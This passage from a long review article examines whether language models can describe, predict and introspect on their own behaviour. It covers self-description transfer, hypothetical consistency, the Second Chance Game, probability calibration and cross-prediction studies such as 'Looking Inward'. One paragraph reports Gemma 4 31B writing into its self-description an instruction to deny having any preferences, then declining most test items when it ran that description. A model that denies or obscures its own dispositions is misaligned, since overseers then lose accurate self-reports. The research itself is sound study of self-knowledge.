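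Native descriptions produced no average gain. At 500 words, the receiver became significantly less like the author in 10 of the 20 pairs and significantly more like it in only one. These losses were small, and unrelated prose caused a loss of about the same size, so they are weak evidence about self-descriptions in particular. The upper 95% bound on the average gain is more informative, since it was below 0.01 in every version with the description in the system prompt.

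The researchers then tried to recover the effect. They told authors what the description was for, told receivers to answer exactly as the entity described would, had another model reword the text, and had an optimiser rewrite it five times using the receiver's errors. None of these changes produced an average gain.

With a list of the author's answers to all 110 items in the prompt, receivers reached a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960 across three groups of models, close to repeatability. Receivers could therefore change their choices when the prompt specified the answers. This is the Quine Test's version of "repeat this text", since the receiver only has to look up each answer. In the first group, the author did no better with the list than the other models.

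A list of the author's choices on other items would be a fairer test, because the receiver would have to generalise. After the researchers corrected two problems in their first attempt, such examples produced an average change of −0.008, too close to zero to count as an effect. The first attempt had shown losses of 0.06 to 0.09. Every line of its prompt put the chosen option first, which led receivers to choose the first option 63% of the time, up from about 50%. The examples also came from items on which models' choices tended to change with the order of the options.

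#### Assigned personalities

Receivers might be unable to act on a general description of someone's preferences. To check this, the researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each, one favouring caution and human oversight, one favouring autonomy and discovery, and one favouring the greatest total welfare. A model made its choices under a policy, and those choices became the new target. The model then wrote a self-description, still under the policy, and other models acted on it.

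This time the description raised fidelity to the target by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy text itself (0.198), and the difference may be due to chance. On the same items, the same receivers gained nothing from native descriptions (−0.010). So the receivers can turn a general description into choices, and writing a self-description loses little when there is a policy to describe.

Policy descriptions had more room to improve fidelity than native descriptions did, so the results don't show that native descriptions are ten or twenty times worse. The policies moved the models far from their usual choices, so the baseline for those comparisons was about 0.68, roughly 0.30 below repeatability. The native comparisons in the same group of models started from 0.863, about 0.12 below repeatability. But the smaller room for improvement can't explain why native descriptions produced no gain, because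 the list of answers raised fidelity by 0.097 within the same 0.12.

A more important difference is that the author had a text to work from only when it was given a policy. The policy's rules were in its prompt, so it could restate them, much as a program quine copies from its stored template. Its ordinary preferences come from its training, and it may be unable to describe them precisely enough to decide the test items. The experiment is compatible with this explanation but doesn't isolate it, as Babu and colleagues acknowledge.

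The study also tested whether models have an advantage in describing their own choices. In one comparison, a model and several others wrote descriptions from a record of that model's choices, and it was not told that the choices were its own. When the same model then ran the descriptions, its own scored 0.852 and those by other models scored 0.846. The study found no sign of privileged access when all the models had the same evidence.

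#### What the description does to its reader

A model's choices change even when it reads its own self-description. With a 500-word self-description in the prompt, fidelity to the model's usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918 on average, and to 0.843 for Grok 4.3. A text of the same length about ocean currents lowered the average to 0.954, and one about everyday scenes lowered it to 0.943, so a good part of the shift comes from having any long text in the prompt. Another model's self-description lowered it to 0.926, nearly as far as the model's own, so the effect doesn't depend on the model recognising itself. It may not depend on talk of identity either, because self-descriptions also contain first-person language and instructions that the unrelated texts lacked.

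Receivers' choices changed mostly in ways that had little to do with the author. A 500-word description changed a receiver's choice rate by 0.119 per item on average, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose and 0.044 between two runs with no new text. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the receiver ended up further from the author than it started. Receivers moved more towards the true author than towards the third model in their group in 46 of 96 cases, about what guessing would give. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that chatbots describe themselves in similar terms.

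A self-description would be self-consistent if it were still accurate after its author had read it. The measured shift doesn't show whether these descriptions meet that standard, because fidelity compares the author's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, not with the description. A model could move away from its usual choices because it followed an inaccurate description perfectly or because a long prompt distracted it.

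#### Why a description can fail and still be true

A true description may be too general for a reader to predict the choices in the test. For example, "I try to be accurate and clear" could be correct about a model without telling a reader whether it prefers the rounded figure or the exact one. Babu and colleagues therefore say that a failed reconstruction doesn't by itself show that a description is inaccurate.

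The receiving model may also apply the words by its own standards, so that "cautious" leads two models to different choices. This can't be the full explanation, since the models that wrote the descriptions moved away from their usual choices when they read their own words, and on average moved further than after reading unrelated prose. Successful transfer also doesn't show that a model introspected, because a model given a policy in its prompt can paraphrase the prompt. To find out whether a description is true, an experimenter would have to compare each of its claims with the relevant choices.

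The findings are also limited in scope. The test uses short forced choices in English, and a description might carry over a model's style or reasoning without affecting those choices. The researchers tried prompting but not fine-tuning (further training on the description), and they ran most models without extended reasoning. They tested the assigned policies on only one group of three models. For six of the ten models, they measured the usual choices with the same answers they had used to select the test items. Their confidence intervals cover variation between items, not between models or descriptions, so the tight bound on the gain applies only to these descriptions and models. DeepSeek V3 was the receiver in every case where a native description produced a significant gain, which suggests that the result could depend on which models are tested.

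Fidelity also doesn't capture one of the clearest effects in the data. Gemma 4 31B wrote a 500-word description, meant for another system to run, that included an instruction to deny having any preferences. The model had given a usable answer 97% of the time in a pilot with the generic prompt, but it gave one in only 163 of 440 attempts (37%) when it ran its own description. The description became accurate because the model followed it. But fidelity is calculated only from answered items, and since this run covered only 54 of the 110, the researchers excluded it from the averages.

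## Asking a model what it would say, then asking it directly

A self-description is meant to cover a model's behaviour in general, but a narrower test can check its prediction of a single reply. In one run, the experimenter asks the model directly for the best film of 2022 and records its reply, called the object-level answer. In another run, she asks a hypothetical question about what the model would say if someone asked it for the best film of 2022. This is a separate-context design, so the model can't make its prediction true by complying with it.

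### Hypothetical consistency

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this test. Let *M*(*P*) be the model's reply to a prompt *P* under greedy decoding, and let *T*(*P*) be a prompt that asks what the model would reply to *P*. The model is hypothetically consistent if *M*(*T*(*P*)) means the same as *M*(*P*) for every prompt *P* and every such template *T*. A model fails if it names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film but predicts that it would name *Turning Red*. No real model passes for every prompt, so the researchers measured how often the two replies match.

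They thought this was necessary for multi-step reasoning. For example, to give the running time of the best film of 2022 straight away, a model has to choose a film without naming it first.

Chen and colleagues used multiple choice because software can't easily judge whether two free-form replies mean the same thing. They took 400 passages from Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in the models' training data, and 400 opening lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Four GPT-3 models of different sizes continued each text. They then showed a model the text again with five possible continuations of one to six words: its own, one from each of the other three models, and the words that came next in the source. The model had to answer with the letter of its own continuation.

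One passage describes a quilt, begun in 1856, with the autographs of celebrities and politicians. The passage stops after the word "Other", and the model has to pick the next three words.

| Option | Continuation | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A | famous quilts include | babbage-001 |
| B | figures represented on | the Wikipedia article |
| C | notable quilt authors | ada-001, the smallest model |
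| D | signatures include abolitionists | curie-001 |
| E | notable figures whose | davinci-003, the largest model |

The right answer is E when davinci-003 takes the test and C when ada-001 does. A model that guesses will be right 20% of the time.

The researchers used four templates. Some made clear that the question was about the model, using phrases such as "my next 3 words would be". The template in the quilt example asks only for the next three words after the passage. A reader could think this means how the article continues, in which case B would be right. Each prompt also contained between one and ten solved examples in which the model's own continuation was the correct choice, so the model had to infer the question's meaning from these. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over all four templates, so their results can't show which wordings worked.

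The three smaller models scored close to chance. Davinci-003 scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on DailyDialog, and it did no better with longer continuations. In an additional test, GPT-4 replaced davinci-003 and scored 59.9% on DailyDialog with six-word continuations, but only 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia. The replies date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the design still illustrates a general problem.

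A correct letter doesn't show that the model predicted its own words, because those words are among the options. The model could read all five and pick the one that seems to follow most naturally, without working out a continuation of its own. If the largest model also writes the best continuations, a habit of picking the best text would raise its score above chance but not the smaller models' scores. The solved examples could teach the same habit.

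GPT-4's results look more like recognition than prediction. It was the only chat model in its group, so its replies to a line of conversation probably differed in style from the other models' replies. Six words show more of a style than one word, but they are no easier to predict. This isn't decisive, because extra words could also help a model that roughly predicts its continuation and then looks for the closest match.

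Multiple-choice scores can also understate what a model knows. The small models chose letters more or less at random, perhaps because they couldn't handle multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues considered the scores a lower bound on consistency, because a model that wrote "notable people whose" instead of the letter E got no credit. But recognition can raise a score, so the scores aren't a lower bound on the ability to predict.

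Replies from separate runs can also agree without any prediction. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one correct continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to keep adding four, but with 15 under another rule on the list the models received. Each model gave the next number in one run and the rule in another. The two answers were consistent 67% of the time for text-davinci-003 and 82% for GPT-4. Independent choices among the correct answers would have matched only 9% to 15% of the time.

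This agreement stayed about the same whether the prompt asked for the most likely answer, for answers that matched each other, or for a random choice among the valid ones. However, when the models were given their own number and rule together and asked whether the two matched, the two older models overestimated their consistency and GPT-4 underestimated it. A model's answers can therefore be consistent even if the model doesn't correctly identify them as consistent.

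### Predicting a word or a verdict

In the word-prediction task from *Me, Myself, and π*, the model must write the predicted word itself rather than choose from options. Naphade and colleagues say in the main text that they ask for words up to the tenth, but the appendix with the exact prompts lists only the first, second and third. If the task covered only those three, the scores are less impressive, because a reply's opening is its most predictable part. Predicting the second word still requires some foresight, since the model usually has to allow for a first word that it hasn't written.

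In a second task, the model predicts its own verdict on an ethical dilemma. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas by combining a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth) with a relationship, a setting and a complication. They kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. The model then dealt with each dilemma in three ways:

- It reasoned step by step and stated how likely it was to take action A or action B. The average over ten runs is the target.
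- It predicted, without reasoning, what probabilities a "future version of yourself" would state after reasoning.
- It stated its probabilities immediately, with no mention of a future self.

In a third task, the model saw one of its own replies and had to identify which wording of a question had produced it. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | *k*-th word | Verdict after reasoning | Original wording |
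|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 65.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6 | 62.7 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8 | 61.4 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6 | 64.0 | 46.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 |

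The word scores are the easiest to interpret because the models wrote their normal replies at temperature 0. A perfect predictor would therefore score close to 100%, and most of the errors are wrong predictions rather than the result of randomness in the replies. Newer models weren't necessarily better at this; Gemini 3 Flash came ninth. The scores have no simple baseline to compare them with, such as always guessing the most common word in that position.

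The other columns are harder to interpret. Naphade and colleagues define the verdict task by a measure of divergence and don't explain how they turned it into a percentage. For the wording task, their main text describes five options but the printed prompt has three. With three options, chance is 33%, and nine of the ten models scored within 14 points of that. In a fourth task, the model wrote ten clues to a secret word and a fresh run of the same model guessed it. Every model scored above 90%, so the task hardly distinguishes them, and good clues would help any competent guesser.

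#### Other models as predictors

Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict one another. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021), and the researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. However, the prompts they print for predicting a word, a verdict or a wording all use "you" or "I", so it's unclear whether the other models were told whose reply they were predicting, or shown any of that model's earlier replies. The comparison's fairness depends on this evidence, because a model that has never seen the target's replies is a weak baseline.

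#### Predicting the result of reasoning

GPT-5.2's prediction of its later verdict was much closer to the target than its immediate answer was. The dilemma was the same in both cases, so the change in wording caused the difference. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without working through the reasoning.

Mentioning a future self may merely make the model more cautious, which would improve its score without any self-knowledge. The measure of closeness, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose the model gives action A a 60% chance after reasoning. An immediate answer of 95% has a divergence of 0.56 from this target, while a prediction of 70% has a divergence of only 0.02. But an answer of 50%, which requires no information about the later verdict, also has a divergence of 0.02. An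 experimenter could test this explanation by asking the model to predict what another careful reasoner would conclude, or by asking it to avoid extreme probabilities.

The prediction prompt also tells the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", so the model might be describing AI models in general. The paper does not vary this wording or that of the word-prediction prompt, so the results don't show whether the predictions would hold if the prompts were paraphrased.

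#### The proposed mechanism

To find out what the prediction prompt changes inside a model, Naphade and colleagues studied another model, Qwen3-32B, whose internal activity they could inspect. They first used the logit lens, which shows what a model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In their example, the immediate answer and the prediction diverged at layer 60.

They then looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each token so far. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, attention was more spread out in the prediction run. That token's weight on itself was 0.059 in the immediate run and 0.008 in the prediction run. The researchers call this attention diffusion and suggest that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as step-by-step reasoning would.

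Two pieces of evidence support the idea. When the researchers put the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate run, this reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. And across the dilemmas, the attention at layer 60 was consistently more spread out in the prediction run (*p* < 10⁻¹²). (One sentence in the paper has the direction reversed, but the graph is clear.)

The swap is causal evidence that attention at this layer affects the answer. But it leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained, and it doesn't show that the wider attention carries any information about the later verdict. Attention could also be wider because the prediction prompt is longer than the immediate one, since attention tends to spread when there are more tokens. A control prompt of the same length that doesn't ask for a prediction would help separate the effect of length from the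 effect of asking for a prediction.

#### Where the ability might come from

In a small experiment on how a model could learn to predict itself without being taught to, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be an arbitrary word from a list of 50. They then asked it questions like "What will my first word likely be?" Its predictions improved, even though this training had included no such questions.

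So a prediction can follow a change in behaviour from one kind of prompt to another. But the researchers let the model answer only with words from the list, and the prediction prompt contained the original question. A model could therefore pass by learning to associate the question with the word, without examining anything about itself. Much ordinary self-prediction may work this way, as Naphade and colleagues suggest.

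### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

An experimenter can also set a task that requires the model to predict its own answer, without asking for the prediction. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Second Chance Game. A model first answers a set of difficult questions. Later it sees one of them again, without its old answer, and is told, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." Sometimes the old answer was in fact correct. To follow the instruction, the model has to know what it would have answered.

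A model might give a different answer just because the prompt is different. In another of Ackerman's games, models changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, although nothing in the prompt called for a change. This is a difficulty for hypothetical questions too, because the words around a question can alter the answer that the model works out. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the message said "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is

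(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral message and 60% in the game, it scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A model that changes all of its answers in the game scores 1.

Many of the models scored above zero, and the newer and larger ones tended to do better, but the effect was modest. Ackerman reports that even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A model picking at random from the four options would change its answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often than that.

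#### Ruling out other strategies

A model could raise its score without knowing its old answer, for instance by choosing at random, choosing something implausible or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the 12 models and settings that returned token probabilities, using multiple-choice questions from two sets, one on science and one on general facts:

- Random choice would give chance accuracy on the questions that the model had first got wrong. All the models with raised change rates did better than chance.
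- A model that picks implausible options would not favour its original second choice. Most models did favour it when they changed their answer.
- Added noise would make the model's probabilities more even than they were at first. This happened in several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning turned off, passed them all only on the science questions. Failing the noise check doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge, since the strange prompt may have confused it.

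The passes are good evidence that these models can work out a likely answer and avoid it, but weaker evidence that they have knowledge about themselves in particular. If nearly any language model would choose option B, a model can avoid B by assuming that the most tempting answer was wrong. It will then fall back on the second most tempting option, which is probably its own second choice as well. An experimenter could test this by telling one model that another model's hidden answer was wrong and checking whether it avoids that answer equally well.

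When Ackerman shortened the instruction to "Your answer was incorrect. Choose again" and dropped a related line from the system prompt, models changed their answers less often, so the word "different" had evidently caused some of the changes. The pattern across models was similar.

Grok 3's results show that a model can describe its own answer but fail to avoid it. In the other game, models could pass a question to a teammate, and Grok 3 sometimes did so while adding what it would have answered. For short factual questions, these remarks often matched its original answers, especially where it had been confident. In one case, it wrote that it would have answered "Fenerbahçe Grundig", which was its original answer. Yet on the same kind of question, its change rate in the Second Chance Game did not rise at all. One possible reason is that a model can finish the sentence "If I were to answer,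 I would say" just by answering the question, while avoiding the answer requires using it without writing it down.

### Probabilities and sampled frequencies

When a model samples its replies, the correct prediction is a probability for each possible reply. The model must also be able to produce outcomes at a rate that appears in the prompt. A person who wants a 40% chance of something can roll dice, but a language model can only use the probabilities it assigns to its next tokens.

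Older models were bad at this. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes someone reaching blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o mini often favoured whichever colour came first in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. The choice of colour words also shifted the probabilities.

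Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) that smaller open models still have this problem and that training can reduce it. They asked 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, for one random number from a stated distribution, and repeated each request 1,000 times in separate runs. Before training, Qwen3-14B's median error was about a quarter of the distance between the target distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles. The models also had trouble with requests that stated no distribution. Gemma 3 27B gave about six different answers on average when asked 100 times for something like a random city or animal.

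The researchers compared two training methods. The first trains the model on the exact probability of each possible next token. For example, if the model should output 10 50% of the time, 11 30% of the time and 20 20% of the time, and it writes one digit at a time, it learns to start with "1" 80% of the time and to follow that "1" with "0" 62.5% of the time. The second trains the model to reproduce many random draws from the target distribution. With either method, Qwen3-14B's error on types of distribution that hadn't appeared in training fell from 0.25 to about 0.1.

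The improvement held for every rewording the researchers tried. They wrote the parameters in a computer format, added an irrelevant sentence about the weather at the start, and rephrased the instruction as a polite question. For every model, the trained versions did better on their worst wording than the original did on its best. The computer format caused the most trouble for the smallest Qwen models.

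Requests that only imply the distribution were harder. Baldelli and colleagues asked models for medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. After training, most models spread the answers somewhat more evenly, but some began to write questions that didn't fit the format. Training also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 62% to 2% or 3%, although Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the same test didn't fall. Neither changing the temperature nor prompting the model to invent a random string first was a reliable substitute for training.

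These experiments don't cover probabilities that the model states. To test them, the experimenter would ask in one run how likely the model's story is to end in "blue", then count how often it does in many other runs that don't contain the model's estimate. The dilemma task in *Me, Myself, and π* resembles this, but it compares one stated probability with another and never counts the model's choices.

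If the stated number stays in the context, the model's skill at sampling determines which forecasts can come true. As before, *f*(*p*) is the probability that a story ends in "blue" after an opening line that gives this ending probability *p*. If a model always writes the likelier option, as GPT-4o nearly did with the marbles, *f* is a step function, equal to 0 when *p* is below a half and 1 when it is above. Only the forecasts 0 and 1 are then sure to be fixed points, and an announced 40% is wrong however well the model knows its habits. If training like that of Baldelli and colleagues carried over to stories, *f*(*p*) would be close to *p* everywhere. Almost any number the model announced would then be accurate, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the model had foreseen the ending.

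## Training a model to predict itself and comparing it with an outside predictor

In *Me, Myself, and π*, models predicted their own replies better than other models did, but the other models may never have seen a reply from the model they were predicting. A fair test of privileged access has to give the outside predictor the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) did this by fine-tuning one model, M1, on thousands of facts about M1's own answers, and a different model, M2, on the same facts. Both models then predicted M1's answers on new tasks. M2 should do about as well as M1 if M1 has only those facts to go on, so if M1 does better, it may have a source of information that M2 lacks.

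### The second letter of the next word

Suppose M1 would continue the text "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The hypothetical question quotes the text and asks for the second character of the model's response, so the right answer is "u". For a model that would write "Everest", it is "v". The answer depends on what the model would write, so facts about mountains are not enough to determine it.

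The test resembles the one for hypothetical consistency, except that the model predicts a property of its reply instead of the whole reply. If asked "What would you say to this?", a model could ignore those opening words and answer the quoted prompt. To give a property such as the second letter, it has to choose a word without writing it and then work out the spelling. The researchers allowed no written reasoning. They collected the object-level answers in separate runs at temperature 0, which puts the noise ceiling close to 100%.

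Other questions asked for the first or third character, one of the first three words, whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be B or D, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The prompts came from 12 datasets, six for training and six for testing. For example, the models trained on sequences of countries and colours and were tested on sequences of animals. Both halves used the same properties, so a model could practise predicting a second letter in training but had to do it with unfamiliar material in the test.

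The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples. This training slightly changed M1's answers, so they recorded the answers again and trained M2 on the new ones. That should have given M2 a small advantage, because the test used the new answers too.

The researchers also tested each pair of models in both directions, with each model predicting the other as well as itself. If Llama 3.1 70B predicts Llama better than GPT-4o does, Llama might be better at this kind of question, or its training settings might have worked better. In that case, Llama should also predict GPT-4o better than GPT-4o does. If each model is better at predicting itself, a difference in general skill can't explain both results.

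### Results of the comparison

The table shows accuracy on the six test datasets, in percent.

| Model being predicted | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Another model trained on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4 | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 0.8 points below self-prediction |

GPT-4o predicted itself 13 points better than Llama did, and Llama predicted itself 17 points better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the models trained to predict it. GPT-3.5's advantage was tiny, and it disappeared on the datasets used for training.

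These averages combine yes-or-no questions with questions about letters and words, so 49.4% means little without a baseline. Binder and colleagues used the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. For example, if a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%. Before training, the models scored about as well as this baseline. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its reply.

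Part of the improvement came from getting the models to answer at all. According to the first version of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as wrong. This makes the scores from before training hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the comparison between M1 and M2, since both had been trained.

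The researchers checked several other explanations for M1's advantage:

- M2 might have needed more examples. But GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after 10,000 examples, and it levelled off at 35.2%.
- M1 might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence. A more capable M2 should then have learned the rule too.
- Training might have made M1's answers more predictable. The advantage remained when the researchers chose prompts on which the answers were about as varied before training as after it.

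Another difficulty is that M2's training questions also said "you", although the correct answers were M1's, so M2 had to learn not to answer for itself. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough for M2 to learn this, and early experiments supported that expectation. Training M2 on questions that name M1 would be a more direct check.

The best evidence that M1 used more than the training facts comes from its probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no information about the alternatives. Even so, on animal sequences, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on the same answers,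 predicted Llama with an error of 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

### Changing the model and asking again

M1 might have memorised a general picture of its own behaviour during training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. This changed many of GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and the researchers then asked it to predict its own answers to prompts where they had changed.

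| Property | Matches the old answer (%) | Matches the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5 | 43.6 |
| Second character | 23.7 | 33.8 |
| Third character | 18.3 | 24.9 |
| Ethical stance | 24.0 | 76.0 |
| Among given options | 33.6 | 66.4 |
| Average over all properties | 21.7 | 35.4 |

The predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old. The last two properties before the average have yes-or-no answers, so every prediction matches either the old answer or the new one, and guessing would match each 50% of the time. The difference is clear for these two properties and much smaller for single letters.

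This makes memorised facts about the old model an unlikely explanation. But the experiment included no outside predictor, so another model trained on Claude's 1,000 answers might also have guessed how GPT-4o would change. Binder and colleagues think this unlikely and call the result indirect evidence.

### Simulating an answer and reading off a property

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts itself in two steps, which they call self-simulation. In its earlier layers, it processes the quoted text much as it would if that text were the whole prompt, and arrives at "Fuji". In later layers, it extracts the second letter, "u". Self-simulation would explain why the predictions track both the most likely answer and the alternatives, and why they change when the model changes. The researchers did not look inside the models to check whether this happens.

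The account also fits the main failure, which is that models couldn't beat the baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. A model may be able to prepare a word or two before it starts writing, but it is unlikely to prepare a whole review. The colour at the end of a 200-word story is hard to predict in the same way.

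In another failure, models learned to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", but they were no better at this than an outside predictor. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps a model changes its answer mostly on certain kinds of question, and an outside predictor can learn which ones.

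The training didn't give the models broader self-knowledge either. On tests of how much models know about themselves and their situation, they improved at predicting their own tokens but not consistently at anything else. They also didn't clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Similarity as the explanation

M1 could have an advantage in predicting its own behavior simply because M2 is less similar to M1 than M1 is to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that GPT-4o and Llama differ too much for a comparison between them to rule this out. Having each model also predict the other doesn't help, because each is still most similar to itself.

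Their alternative is to compare a model with near-identical twins. They measured how 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, judge pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

For the second measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked each model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. They correlated model A's ΔMeta with model B's ΔDirect for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a twin, such as a copy trained from different random starting values.

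The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model had no extra advantage in matching its own. A model's correlation with itself differed significantly only from the correlation between unrelated models. The models judged grammar better than chance by both measures, so misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain the result. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no evidence of privileged access.

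The study by Song and colleagues is a good reason to control for similarity, but it doesn't directly test Binder and colleagues' finding. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and the earlier experiments had found little self-knowledge without it. More importantly, "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, so a model can answer it correctly even if its own probabilities favour the other sentence. The comparison with the most similar models also relies on a single family, OLMo 2, the only one that came in several versions with different starting values.

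A combined experiment would train a twin of M1 on M1's answers and test which of the two predicts M1 better. If the twin did equally well, M1 might still be simulating its answer, but the simulation would produce what any model of its kind would say. If M1 did better, it would have information specific to itself. The outcome matters to anyone using self-reports to find out how a model differs from closely related ones.

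### A stricter definition and the temperature test

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues against the looser definition proposed by Comşa and Shanahan, who count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. In the paper's counterexample, a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The patient can then correctly report a fever, and his report depends on the state of his body, but he has not introspected.

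In Comşa and Shanahan's example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and requested a factual style, a crazy style or no particular style. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

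In a second experiment, models judged sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures. They judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and overall accuracy was no better than chance.

The result shows how easily a model can seem to report an internal state when it is only judging a text. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because temperature is an unusual thing to ask about. The sampling program applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so even a model with excellent access to its own internal activity could judge the temperature only from the words already sampled.

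Song and colleagues propose that introspection must give more reliable information about internal states than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Read strictly, this requirement seems to exclude self-prediction as Binder and colleagues tested it. To learn what M1 would answer, a third party can simply give M1 the prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and gives a far better answer. Binder and colleagues say that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. Yet Song and colleagues cite the result from Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models. This fits their requirement only if the third party may study M1's past answers but may not run M1 on the new prompt. That restriction makes sense in an experiment and for questions that nobody can check by running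 the model.

### What the input gives away

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether apparent self-monitoring could come from the wording of the input. In one design they examined, a model is given example sentences with labels computed from its hidden states, which are its internal activity while it reads each sentence, and then has to label new sentences. Earlier researchers had taken success at this as evidence that models can monitor their internal activity.

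But the hidden states depend on the sentences, so a label computed from them may just reflect a property of the text. One version of the test uses descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". If the label mostly separates wrong actions from harmless ones, a model can learn to predict it by judging the actions.

Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they scrambled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction in the model's hidden states. The new labels still came from the model's internal activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell close to the level achieved by always giving the most common label. Second, they trained a simple classifier on the sentences' word representations before the model had processed them in context. The classifier did about as well as the model, and often better.

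They state the requirement for privileged access in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input *t*, hidden states *h*(*t*) and a label *y*, they require *I*(*t*; *y*) to be low and *I*(*h*(*t*); *y*) to be high. Taken literally, this is impossible in an ordinary run without random steps, because the input determines the hidden states and so in principle reveals everything they reveal. The condition makes sense only for an observer who sees the input but can't reproduce what the model does with it.

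M2 is an observer of this kind. It is given the same prompts as M1 and about 30,000 examples of M1's behaviour, so it is a much stronger check than a simple classifier. If surface features of the prompts were enough to predict M1's behaviour, M2 should have matched M1. The criticism therefore applies less to the cross-prediction results than to the tests that Singh and colleagues repeated. They accept that Binder's models showed some privileged access. They still object that training may have created the ability, and that a model can simulate its answer without inspecting its own hidden states.

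### Self-modelling and introspection

A model that predicts itself correctly has a self-model, in the sense of usable knowledge about its own behaviour, but it may have acquired that knowledge without introspecting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that help to separate the two:

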